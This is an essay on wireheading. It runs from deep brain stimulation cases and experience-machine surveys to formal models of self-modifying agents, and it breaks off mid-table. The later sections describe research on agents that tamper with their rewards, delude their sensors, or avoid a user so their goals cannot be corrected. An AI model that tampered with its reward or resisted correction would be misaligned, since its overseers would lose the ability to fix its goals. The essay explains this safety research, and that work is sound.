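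Desire can exceed pleasure even if the pleasure hasn't faded. Robinson and Berridge say there is little evidence that people usually come to like drugs less as they become addicted. In their theory, the craving grows while the pleasure may stay the same. The woman could have felt a modest pleasure from the start and an increasingly strong desire for it, and she would have behaved much the same as if she had been in bliss.

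Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of another patient who found a reward in a device meant for something else. He had Parkinson's disease and an electrode in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement. He discovered that he could get a "morphine like" sensation by switching the stimulator on and off, without needing a dial, and he grew fond of it. Doctors can also produce euphoria by accident when they adjust stimulators in this area, and Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Euphoria-inducing lead contacts*, have tried to map which electrode contacts cause it.

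### What share of people lose control

Case reports can't show how common compulsive use is, because doctors are much more likely to write up a patient who can't stop than one who finds a pleasant setting and forgets about it. A better guide would be a count of how many people lose control in a large group with access to the same reward. Parkinson's patients who take dopamine drugs are the closest example of such a group.

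Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine. The standard treatment is levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and many patients also take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. Patients keep the pills at home, so they can take more than prescribed. Some develop dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in which they take far more than their movement problems require and keep going even when the extra doses cause involuntary movements and damage their family life.

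Estimates of its prevalence are usually around 3–4% of treated patients. The risk is higher for people who developed Parkinson's young or have a history of heavy drinking, drug use, or depression. Portenoy's patient had one of these risk factors, her history with alcohol.

So the great majority of people with this kind of access do not lose control of it. That is some evidence that access alone does not lead to collapse, but it has several weaknesses. Pills take time to work, while an electrode acts at once, and fast rewards are generally more addictive than slow ones. Prescriptions also limit the supply. Patients may feel wretched as well as stiff when a dose wears off, so some of those who escalate are probably trying to escape a bad state rather than reach a very good one. The true share who escalate may also be higher, because patients have reasons to hide extra doses from the doctor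 who prescribes them.

The same drugs can also cause impulse control disorders, in which the patient develops a compulsion for something other than the drug, most commonly gambling or sex. *True vignettes* (2026), a collection of cases from Parkinson's clinics, warns that patients often hide or play down these compulsions, and advises doctors to ask family and friends. One woman on a dopamine agonist went to buy a vacuum cleaner and found the machines fascinating. She bought a second one for herself, one for her son and a small handheld one, and she still looked at them whenever she visited a department store, though the interest seemed bizarre to her.

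Her case shows what an imprecise edit to wanting might do. The drug made her want vacuum cleaners, which she had never cared about, and she kept wanting them even though she found this odd. She was not wireheading, however, because she was pursuing real vacuum cleaners and had no wish to change her own reward system.

Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, one of the brain's main reward structures, does not seem to weaken self-control in general. Peisker, Schüller and colleagues (2018), in *Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation in Patients with Substance Use Disorders*, tested nine people with severe opioid or alcohol addiction who had received this treatment for at least six months. Each chose 140 times between €20 at once and a larger sum after a delay of up to 180 days. The researchers assumed that a sum *A* that arrives after *D* days has a present value of

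*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a larger *k* means a more impatient person. With *k* = 0.01, for example, €40 in 100 days is worth exactly €20 now. The patients' choices were about the same with the stimulator on as they were after at least 24 hours with it off, and did not differ significantly from those of 18 healthy people. The sample is small, and effects of months of stimulation might outlast a day without it. The patients also received their stimulation continuously as part of a trial, so the result says little about what happens when someone has to press for each dose.

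Accumbens stimulation can even reduce a craving. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received it for an anxiety disorder. His anxiety did not improve, but he unexpectedly became much less dependent on alcohol, which led doctors to try the treatment for addiction. Whether an electrode near the reward system makes a person want more or less seems to depend on its exact position and how the current is delivered.

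### How happy is too happy?

In 2012 a medical journal published "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a paper by two Germans and an American. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the paper's central question is whether doctors or the patient should decide the patient's level of euphoria.

The New York Review of Books describes the case behind it. A young man in Germany suffered from anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and his doctors had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. They then tried different voltages and asked him to rate his anxiety and his happiness:

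| Setting | What the patient reported |
|---|---|
| 1 volt | Still sad and anxious |
| 3 volts | "Relatively happy" |
| 4 volts | No anxiety, happiness ten out of ten |
| 5 volts | So euphoric that he felt he was losing control |

He asked for four volts. The doctors refused and set the device to three.

The patient had tried the maximum of five volts but preferred less, because he disliked the feeling of losing control. This is partial use, like Rick and Iran's, and it counts against the idea that anyone who has felt the strongest available pleasure will insist on it. But he chose in a clinic after brief trials, with doctors present. Portenoy's patient had her dial for years, and her use gradually became compulsive. Nobody knows whether the young man would still have been content with four volts after six months at home.

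The doctors doubted that complete happiness without any anxiety would serve him well in the long run. Anxiety alerts people to danger, and guilt leads them to repair the harm they have done. Someone whose happiness is already ten out of ten can't get happier at good news, or sadder at bad news if the current holds them there. At three volts his mood could presumably still rise and fall, so he could still use it to judge how his life was going.

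Stimulation can also damage the judgement a patient needs to choose a setting, which is a second reason for caution. It sometimes causes mania, in which people feel wonderful and make reckless decisions. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who became violent two days after doctors implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus. He attacked staff and relatives, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current. If a manic patient asked for a higher setting, the request would be partly a result of the stimulation, so there is good reason to ask patients for their preferences when they are calm and the current is low.

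Doctors have to find a safe level for each patient rather than set one voltage limit for everyone, because the same voltage can affect people differently. The young German felt that he was losing control at five volts. The New York Review of Books also describes "Mr. B", a 59-year-old Dutchman who became calmer and better able to resist his compulsions when doctors delivered five-volt pulses to his nucleus accumbens. He also developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which vanished whenever the battery ran down and returned when it was working again. He was happy with the change, but his wife said that he was no longer the man she had married. Doctors may therefore learn about some of the effects only by asking the family.

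Frank asks why patients should not be allowed to set their own moods. In support, Taylor argues in an essay that doctors happily raise a depressed person's mood to the average, which is an arbitrary place to stop. The reply in The New York Review of Books is that we expect feelings to be involuntary, and that talking to someone who could dial them up would be like talking to "a puppet that can pull its own strings".

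The reply is a fair objection to someone who uses a dial to select a suitable amount of grief on the way to a funeral. It is weaker against the young man, who wanted a single higher setting that he would then live with. If his feelings still rose and fell around the new level, they would be no more staged than those of someone born cheerful. The doctors' worry about four volts was a better objection to his request, because at that level his feelings might have stopped changing.

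### How much control patients have now

Most patients today have much less control than Portenoy's patient did. According to MedlinePlus, after the operation they return to the surgeon's office, where staff switch on the stimulator and adjust the current. Many also get a handheld controller that lets them turn the device off or change its strength within limits that the clinic sets and patients can't raise. The 2005 case suggests that these limits would not prevent every kind of misuse, since that patient got his reward by using the on-off switch.

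With some newer devices, patients don't even control when stimulation occurs. Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022), in *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, treated two women with severe obesity who regularly lost control of their eating. For six months the researchers recorded activity in each woman's nucleus accumbens, and found that slow electrical waves grew stronger when she had a craving. They then programmed the device to deliver a short burst of stimulation whenever it detected these waves. Because the same waves occur during sleep, the device delivered stimulation only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The women could swipe a magnet to mark a craving for the researchers, but this didn't trigger stimulation.

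After six months of stimulation, one woman reported 80% fewer episodes of uncontrolled eating and the other 87% fewer. Both had lost weight and said they felt more in control. The trial had no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from the attention they received or from lifestyle changes.

These women had an electrode in a reward structure and used it, in effect, to reduce a desire. The device gave them no way to use it for pleasure, even if it could have produced any. Patients whose clinics limit the controller are also restricted, though less so. If few patients now become addicted to their stimulators, that may be mainly because the devices prevent it, and the low number is weak evidence about what patients would do if they could set the stimulation freely.

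## The experience machine and who would plug in

Philosophers have used an imaginary device to ask what people would choose with no clinic to limit them. *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a tank in which a person floats with electrodes attached to their brain. Neuropsychologists supply whatever experiences the person has ordered. The person might believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend, when neither is happening. Customers pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years' worth. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them.

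Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the machine is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines them to a world that other people made and cuts them off from anything deeper. He thought this last reason explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

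Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person they would like to be. Nozick thought nobody would use it to become brave and kind and then plug into the experience machine, and he concluded that people care about more than their experiences and character. A result machine produces in the world any result its user would have produced, such as a real novel. He still found these machines disturbing, because they live people's lives for them.

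Robert Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, the choice is for the rest of one's life, friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and users forget that they entered. He also gave an example that needs no technology, in which a man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, and never finds out that his friends snicker at the art, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however good it felt.

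Nozick accepted some uses of the machine. He thought a temporary visit might teach people something, and that its pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses".

### How the machine differs from a mood dial

The experience machine supplies a whole false world, so it edits beliefs as well as feelings, whereas a brain electrode gives a rat or a patient only a feeling or an urge. The machine may even have to edit what users believe about themselves. The philosopher Belshaw, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that an ordinary person who suddenly found themselves rivalling Proust would think it odd. He doubts that anyone could undergo such deep changes and remain the same person.

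Most of the reasons for refusing the machine don't apply to a dial that changes only mood. Someone who turns up their mood and goes to work is still doing real things among real people and still has a character. Portenoy's patient lost much of this by neglecting it, not because she had false beliefs about where she was.

Nozick gives a reason in his 1989 book that does apply, which is that people want their emotions, or at least the important ones, to rest on facts and to fit them. When Iran Deckard felt nothing in her empty building, all her beliefs were true but her mood did not fit them. Someone who cared a great deal about truth but less about whether their feelings were fitting could therefore consistently refuse the machine and accept the dial.

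Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that the experience machine is a bad test of attitudes to pleasure because its users can also experience pursuing truth, beauty or philosophy. She proposes a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and imagines every sentient being connected to one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes.

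This survey question is the closest to wireheading, and the answers are lopsided. But it is about everyone's future rather than a private choice. Many people who would hate to see the whole world on heroin might still choose to wirehead themselves, especially if they thought they could stop.

### An argument about value and a prediction about behaviour

Nozick's case is both an argument about value and a prediction about what people would choose, and evidence for one may not support the other. The argument is meant to refute hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If a life in the machine has more pleasure but is worse for that person, hedonism is false. As a prediction, the case suggests that people offered such a machine would turn it down.

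People's choice about whether to plug in may not match their view of whether the machine would be good for them. A person might think the machine bad for them and use it anyway, as many smokers do with cigarettes, or think it would be wonderful for them and refuse because they have children. Löhr (2018) surveyed professional philosophers for *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, and some of those who chose reality answered that they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad.

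Researchers who care about the argument treat answers based on other people's needs as mistakes, because Nozick told readers to set those needs aside. They also try to remove worries about breakdowns and any attachment to life as it is. But these influences are some of the most important data for predicting who would plug in, since real people would have children and would worry about power cuts. A survey that removes them measures more purely what people value but predicts less accurately what they would do.

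The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that survey respondents do not face a real choice or the feelings it would arouse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this detachment is an advantage, since calm people judge value better. That is a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about value, but it concedes Smith's point about what people would do in front of a real machine.

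### People who are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave if they learn they are already in one. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mistake, that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and that you can unplug if you like.

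According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), De Brigard asked groups of 24 students whether they would stay in an experience machine or leave for real life, and described that life differently to each group. 87% preferred to stay when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the reluctance to leave to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are.

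Summaries of the experiment sometimes give only the prison result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13%. This makes the reversal look more complete than it was, because a person can value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it. Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the gap between 87% and 50% is consistent with people valuing both reality and pleasure but giving more weight to pleasure.

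The Monaco result is harder to explain in this way. The life outside was real and very pleasant, so both values favoured leaving, yet half the students stayed. The reason could have been status quo bias, or that they would presumably have had to leave their friends and families behind in the program. Smith argued for the second explanation. He gave his own version, which stressed having to start life anew, to a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% stayed.

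De Brigard maintains his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion to the explanation and cites virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences.

### Boris and the students in Wellington

De Brigard's scenarios swap one status quo for another, so they can't show what people would choose if neither option were the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to write a neutral scenario. He surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original version, 66 (84%) chose reality.

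In the most neutral scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. Of about 80 students asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% said the machine.

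Weijers also reports results for intermediate versions of the scenario. Clearing up distracting details in Nozick's story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points even when students were still choosing for themselves. Choosing for a stranger added another 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. So the status quo directly accounts for only part of the difference. The students seem to have been more cautious with their own lives than with someone else's, which matters for predicting what people would do to themselves.

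A third of the students who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Löhr found similar failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did.

Weijers concluded that his neutral scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. It does give some evidence against the prediction that nearly everyone would refuse. The 55% who chose the machine are still only a bare majority, even though the machine works perfectly and they were choosing for a stranger whose real life has been comparatively miserable.

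### Pills and absent families

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with less disruptive offers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of their participants favoured a short version of the machine, while 53% favoured an "experience pill" that makes life feel much better but leaves the user's perception of the world alone. The study also included a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. This pill is even further from wireheading, since someone who functions better may feel better because their life has actually improved.

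The encyclopedia objects that the experience pill is a different thought experiment, because it makes people choose between pleasure and having appropriate feelings, rather than between pleasure and reality. This is a fair criticism of the pill as a test of Nozick's argument. But a mind that edits its own mood faces exactly the choice the pill presents, so for such a mind the 53% figure for the pill is a better guide than the 29% figure for the machine. Part of the increase may arise only because people are used to taking pills and have never floated in a tank.

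Weijers later ran a larger study with American adults recruited online. The machine in this version offered a far more enjoyable life, free of illness and disability, in which users would meet only simulated people. Of 140 participants, 42% said that accepting a permanent place would be the best thing for themselves. Another 101 people read the same offer with the added detail that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. Participants would never have contact with them again, inside or outside the machine. Of this second group, 68% accepted.

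The addition made reality emptier without making the machine any better, and refusal fell from 58% to 32%. Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people who live in it. That is still a strong reason to refuse, but it lasts only as long as those people stay outside the machine.

Weijers also found that interest in virtual reality and recent depression were among the traits associated with accepting the original offer. With the other significant traits held constant, each step up a scale of how often people had felt depressed in the past week cut the odds of refusing by about 42%. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these associations may be due to chance. The association with depression at least fits Heath's remark about mood and self-stimulation.

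### How hedonists reply

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) blames hedonism's decline on the experience machine objection and the charge that hedonism is a philosophy fit for swine. He thinks philosophers gave up on hedonism too soon. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) offers one of the most thorough replies to the experience machine.

Silverstein distinguishes two senses in which reality can matter to people. They can care about it, or it can affect how well their lives go. Nozick's example establishes only that people care. Silverstein argues that to show reality also affects well-being, Nozick's defenders need a reliable link between what people want for its own sake and what is good for them. He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that everyone craves them above all else and refuses a cure, even though smoking gives them no pleasure.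 Everyone there wants to smoke for its own sake, but smoking does them no good.

The example is less fanciful than it sounds, because the cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they called worthless were in a similar position, at least during the experiment. But the example does not fully answer Nozick, who wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

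Silverstein then tries to explain where the desire comes from. People come to want for their own sake the things that have regularly made them happy. Someone might take up philosophy because it is enjoyable, for instance, and eventually want to do it even on days when it isn't. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people also learn to want the truth. That desire is useful in ordinary life, but the experience machine is the rare case in which being deceived would make them happier, so there the desire misleads them. Silverstein goes further and argues that if happiness is the source of all our desires, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

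Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, denies that the psychological story, even if true, supports hedonism. He compares it with evolution. People may have the values they do because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, but it doesn't follow that reproduction is the only thing worth having. The comparison defeats the claim that the story supports hedonism, but not the more modest claim that people's reaction to experience machines may well be a poor guide, since they learned it in a world without them. Lin claims only that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism, not a decisive one.

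He also recommends replacing the question of whether anyone would plug in with a comparison of two lives that feel exactly the same, one in reality and one in a machine. If the real one is better for the person living it, something besides experience contributes to well-being. This comparison avoids status quo bias because nobody is asked to leave their current life.

Rowland gave 81 people online a similar comparison, rewriting Boris's story so that he would be equally happy in either life. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

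The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland replies that only one of the seventy-three wrote that it made no difference. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a further difficulty for arguments of this form. When both lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so even a person who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, on the 1% chance that reality is worth something. The choice therefore shows that people aren't certain of hedonism, not that they reject it. This objection is weaker against Lin's version, because he asks which life is better, and someone who was merely hedging would have no reason to judge that the real one is.

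### What refusal predicts about a mind that can edit itself

None of the survey participants had used an experience machine, and their answers depended heavily on whether they imagined starting outside or inside it. Most said they would not enter, but between half and seven-eighths of De Brigard's students said they would stay if they were already inside. So a mind's sincere refusal before it has ever edited itself is weak evidence about what it will do after a trial, because the same preference for the status quo that first helped it refuse will then favor keeping the edit.

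How free a mind is to refuse an edit after trying it probably depends on how long the trial lasts. De Brigard's students imagined a whole life in the machine, with everyone they loved inside it. The young German who tried five volts had no time to build a life around that setting, and he asked for four. A mind may be almost as free to refuse after ten minutes as it was before the trial, but perhaps not after two years. An edit could also change the standards the mind uses to judge it, which the surveys did not simulate.

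Minds are likely to resist small edits less than total immersion. More people accepted the experience pill than the machine, and Nozick did not object to limited doses. The surveys asked about single offers, but a mind that can edit its own reward system can make many changes in a row. Suppose it would refuse to raise its mood by ten units at once but would accept one unit, and that it gets used to each new level within a month. If it judges each step only against its present state, it could reach ten in less than a year without making a choice that looked drastic. To prevent this, it would have to compare each step with its original mood or set a limit in advance.

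People may also become more willing to plug in as others do. If people stay in reality largely for their families and friends, everyone who plugs in removes a reason for someone else to stay. A community could lose a few members at a time for years and then lose the rest quickly. A mood dial would have less of this effect as long as its users kept spending time with other people.

Silverstein's account of why people value reality suggests another reason for caution. If people care about the truth because deception has usually hurt them, a mind that can edit its own rewards might not learn to care in the same way. A mind that had always been able to remove the pain of a mistake would have had fewer chances to learn that mistakes are bad. One that gained the ability later would start out caring about the truth as people do, but Silverstein allows that desires fade when experience stops rewarding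 them. Its reluctance to accept false comfort would presumably fade too if that comfort kept feeling good and never led to harm.

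## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

Theorists can specify the motives of a mathematical agent exactly and work out what it would do if it could modify itself, whereas people can only guess whether they would enter an experience machine. Many of these models build on AIXI, a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, treats shorter programs as more likely, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it never fails for lack of intelligence, so any wireheading must result from its motives.

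### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents of this type a device they called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a short program. The box applies the program to whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they count as success:

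| Agent | What counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Fixes the reward at its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Forges the shortest series of observations that would qualify |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Replaces the world with a sequence it can predict |
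| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Avoids using it constantly |

The calculation for the reward-seeker is short. Suppose that reward runs from 0 to 1, that the agent thinks the box exists with probability *p*, and that it would earn *r* per step on average if the box existed and it left the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The first is larger when

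*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that earns 0.5 by doing the task will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. Exploration can make either agent that sure, so doing well at the task only delays the switch to the box.

The knowledge-seeker is different because it learns nothing from the box. It writes the box's program itself, so it can predict whatever the box will show.

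Ring and Orseau also compare the box with drugs. A reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still sees and reasons clearly. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to blind themselves to the world, which is closer to what human drug users do. The difference becomes important once the world can damage the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible damage turns the agent into a simpleton that never gets any reward. They argue that the reward-seeker's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. This is a formal counterpart to Argonov's forecast that people at maximum pleasure would still work on security and energy. A goal-seeker might likewise hide, remove threats or negotiate before using its box.

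Majha and colleagues tested such agents in small simulations, on grids 7 to 20 squares wide. A blue tile replaced the agent's reward with about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules. Agents that planned only a few steps ahead sometimes failed to use the tile, but those with a long enough planning horizon consistently used it. Other versions of the tile rewrote the reward function or the agent's observations, with the same outcome. Since the programmers had built these agents to maximise reward, the simulations are evidence that better planning helps a reward-seeker find the shortcut, but not evidence about agents with other goals.

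### Utility defined over a model of the world

The knowledge-seeker is of limited use as a solution because few people would build a machine just to accumulate surprises. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a solution that would work for ordinary aims, and took his concern for his dogs as a guide. He can't see or hear the dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He judges how happy they are from his mental model of the house rather than from what he can currently see. When he watches a film, he uses its false events to update his model of a make-believe world, not of the real one.

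Hibbard's agent does the same in two steps. It first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the states of that model:

*u*(history) = Σ *P*(*z* | history) · *u*(*z*)

Here *z* is a possible state of the world, and the agent adds up the utility of each state weighted by its probability. To score well, the agent usually needs to know which state it is in, so it must keep observing the world.

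In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, a switch in the environment holds its setting for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box. In the other example, the agent must infer something it never observes directly, and its old information becomes less reliable because each step has a 1% chance of irregularity.

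Hibbard's method requires an irregular world, because in a perfectly regular one, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need observations and would have no reason to protect them. The method also requires designers to describe a goal in terms that the agent can later match to something in a model it has not yet built. For example, a machine that values John Smith's health has to recognise both John Smith and health. Hibbard gives examples rather than a general proof, but Everitt and Hutter define a class of utility functions that depend only on the true state of the world, and find that agents with such functions have no incentive to delude themselves. However, an agent that is still learning its utility function can cheat by distorting the evidence so that an easily satisfied function looks like the right one.

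The obvious objection to Hibbard is that a robot could edit its own memory. Majha and colleagues add that a robot could replace the routine that forms its beliefs with one that treats every observation as good news. They leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to do this. The answer seems to depend on whether the robot scores the plan by its present model of the room or by the model it would have afterwards, much like Tomasik's distinction between current and later standards.

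Hibbard's agents use the present model, and in his 2013 note he explains his own behaviour the same way. He predicts that becoming a methamphetamine addict would stop him valuing his health and his wife. He values both now, so he does not want to become addicted.

### Why an agent would protect its present goals

An agent that judges the future by its present goals has a general reason to keep those goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. Because a change of goals affects everything an agent does afterwards, the agent should guard its utility function more carefully than almost anything else it has.

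The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had built a similar rule into a design. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program judges usefulness by its current utility function, even when the rewrite would change that function.

Hibbard proved a version of the argument for an agent that can replace its whole method of choosing actions at any step. To do better than the original method, a replacement would at some later point have to choose an action with a higher value than the one the original would have chosen. No replacement can do this, because the original always chooses the action with the highest value by the same utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing outside it can read or alter its program, and that it makes a change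 only if it is a strict improvement.

Protecting a goal does not make it a good one. If Omohundro's chess machine aimed for a high count instead of for wins, protecting that goal would not stop it from raising the counter directly. Ring and Orseau likewise note that the Gödel machine's rule would not keep it away from the delusion box. If a machine's present utility function scores the reward it observes, using the box is useful by that function. To prevent both kinds of wireheading, an agent must therefore have goals about the world rather than about its own observations, and it must judge changes to those goals by the goals it has now.

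### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the goal-preservation argument holds and when it fails. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will use from the next step onwards. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor *γ*, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If *x*ₖ is everything that has happened by *k* steps from now, the agent can value a plan in three ways:

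- Hedonistic: the expected sum of *γ*ᵏ · *u*ₖ(*x*ₖ), where *u*ₖ is the utility function the agent will have at that time.
- Ignorant: the expected sum of *γ*ᵏ · *u*₀(*x*ₖ), where *u*₀ is its present utility function, on the assumption that an edit will not change how it acts.
- Realistic: the expected sum of *γ*ᵏ · *u*₀(*x*ₖ), with a correct forecast of how each edit will change how it acts.

A hedonistic agent should install a utility function that gives 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *γ*), and no plan can score higher. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it send a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program sends the command and then only needs to make sure nobody reverses it.

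An ignorant agent always rates editing its utility function and leaving it alone as equally good, because it does not foresee that the edit will affect its behaviour. It has no incentive to wirehead, but nothing stops it from corrupting its own goals by accident, much as a Mars rover might run into a rock and damage its computer.

Only the realistic agent stays safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function. A policy that would act worse at the next step has a lower expected value by the original function, so an optimal agent does not adopt it, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The result is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds for every optimal policy, not only for one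 that avoids changes when there is a tie. Hibbard's version would hold even for an ignorant agent.

A realistic chess program would not send the command, for the same reason that Omohundro's machine leaves its win counter alone. But the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess program could still hack the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

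Realistic agents also resist correction. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent has the same reason to stop them from fixing it as it has to avoid wireheading. An agent that is supposed to keep learning what its designers want might even modify itself to stop learning.

### What the result assumes

The theorem depends on a condition that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), divides this condition into three assumptions.

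One assumption behind Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their utility functions from change is that the utility function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function. An agent might then give itself a real desire for revenge, even if acting on it would harm the agent, because rivals who can see the desire will leave the agent alone. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman and lists it among the exceptions to his argument. An agent could also make itself more cooperative to win others' trust. In both cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has.

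The agent must also be unable to learn about the world by changing its utility function. An agent that edited its goals to see how its owner reacted would break this assumption.

Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that it scores what happens in the world and not what utility function the agent will have. Omohundro's example of a failure is an agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero. He calls this very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build it. A mind that values its own good mood is a much more ordinary failure, because its mood is an output of the system it can edit.

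The 2019 paper tests these ideas on a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees the effect of changing it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores the effect of changes neither seeks nor avoids the user. It passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

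So the ignorance that leaves an agent open to accidents in the 2016 paper is useful here. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Some common learning methods may already favor one option. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will choose the best available action next, so it may ignore later changes to the agent's goals. Variants of SARSA, which learn from the action the agent actually takes next, may take those changes into account.

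The paper also describes an agent that treats the intended goal as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. On the same grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. But its designers have to specify correctly how feedback relates to the goal, or the agent may dismiss good advice as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force to get more information.

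Yampolskiy concludes in his survey that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many believe such machines will choose not to wirehead. The theorem is sound for the agents it describes, so the dispute is about whether real machines will be like them.

### How much weight on mood is enough?

A simple example shows how easily the state-based assumption can fail. Suppose a mind's work and mood are each worth 1 unit per step. The mind can permanently edit itself to raise its mood to 10, but it will then do no work. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total.

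| What the mind counts | Total without the edit | Total with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Only future felt reward | 10 | 100 |
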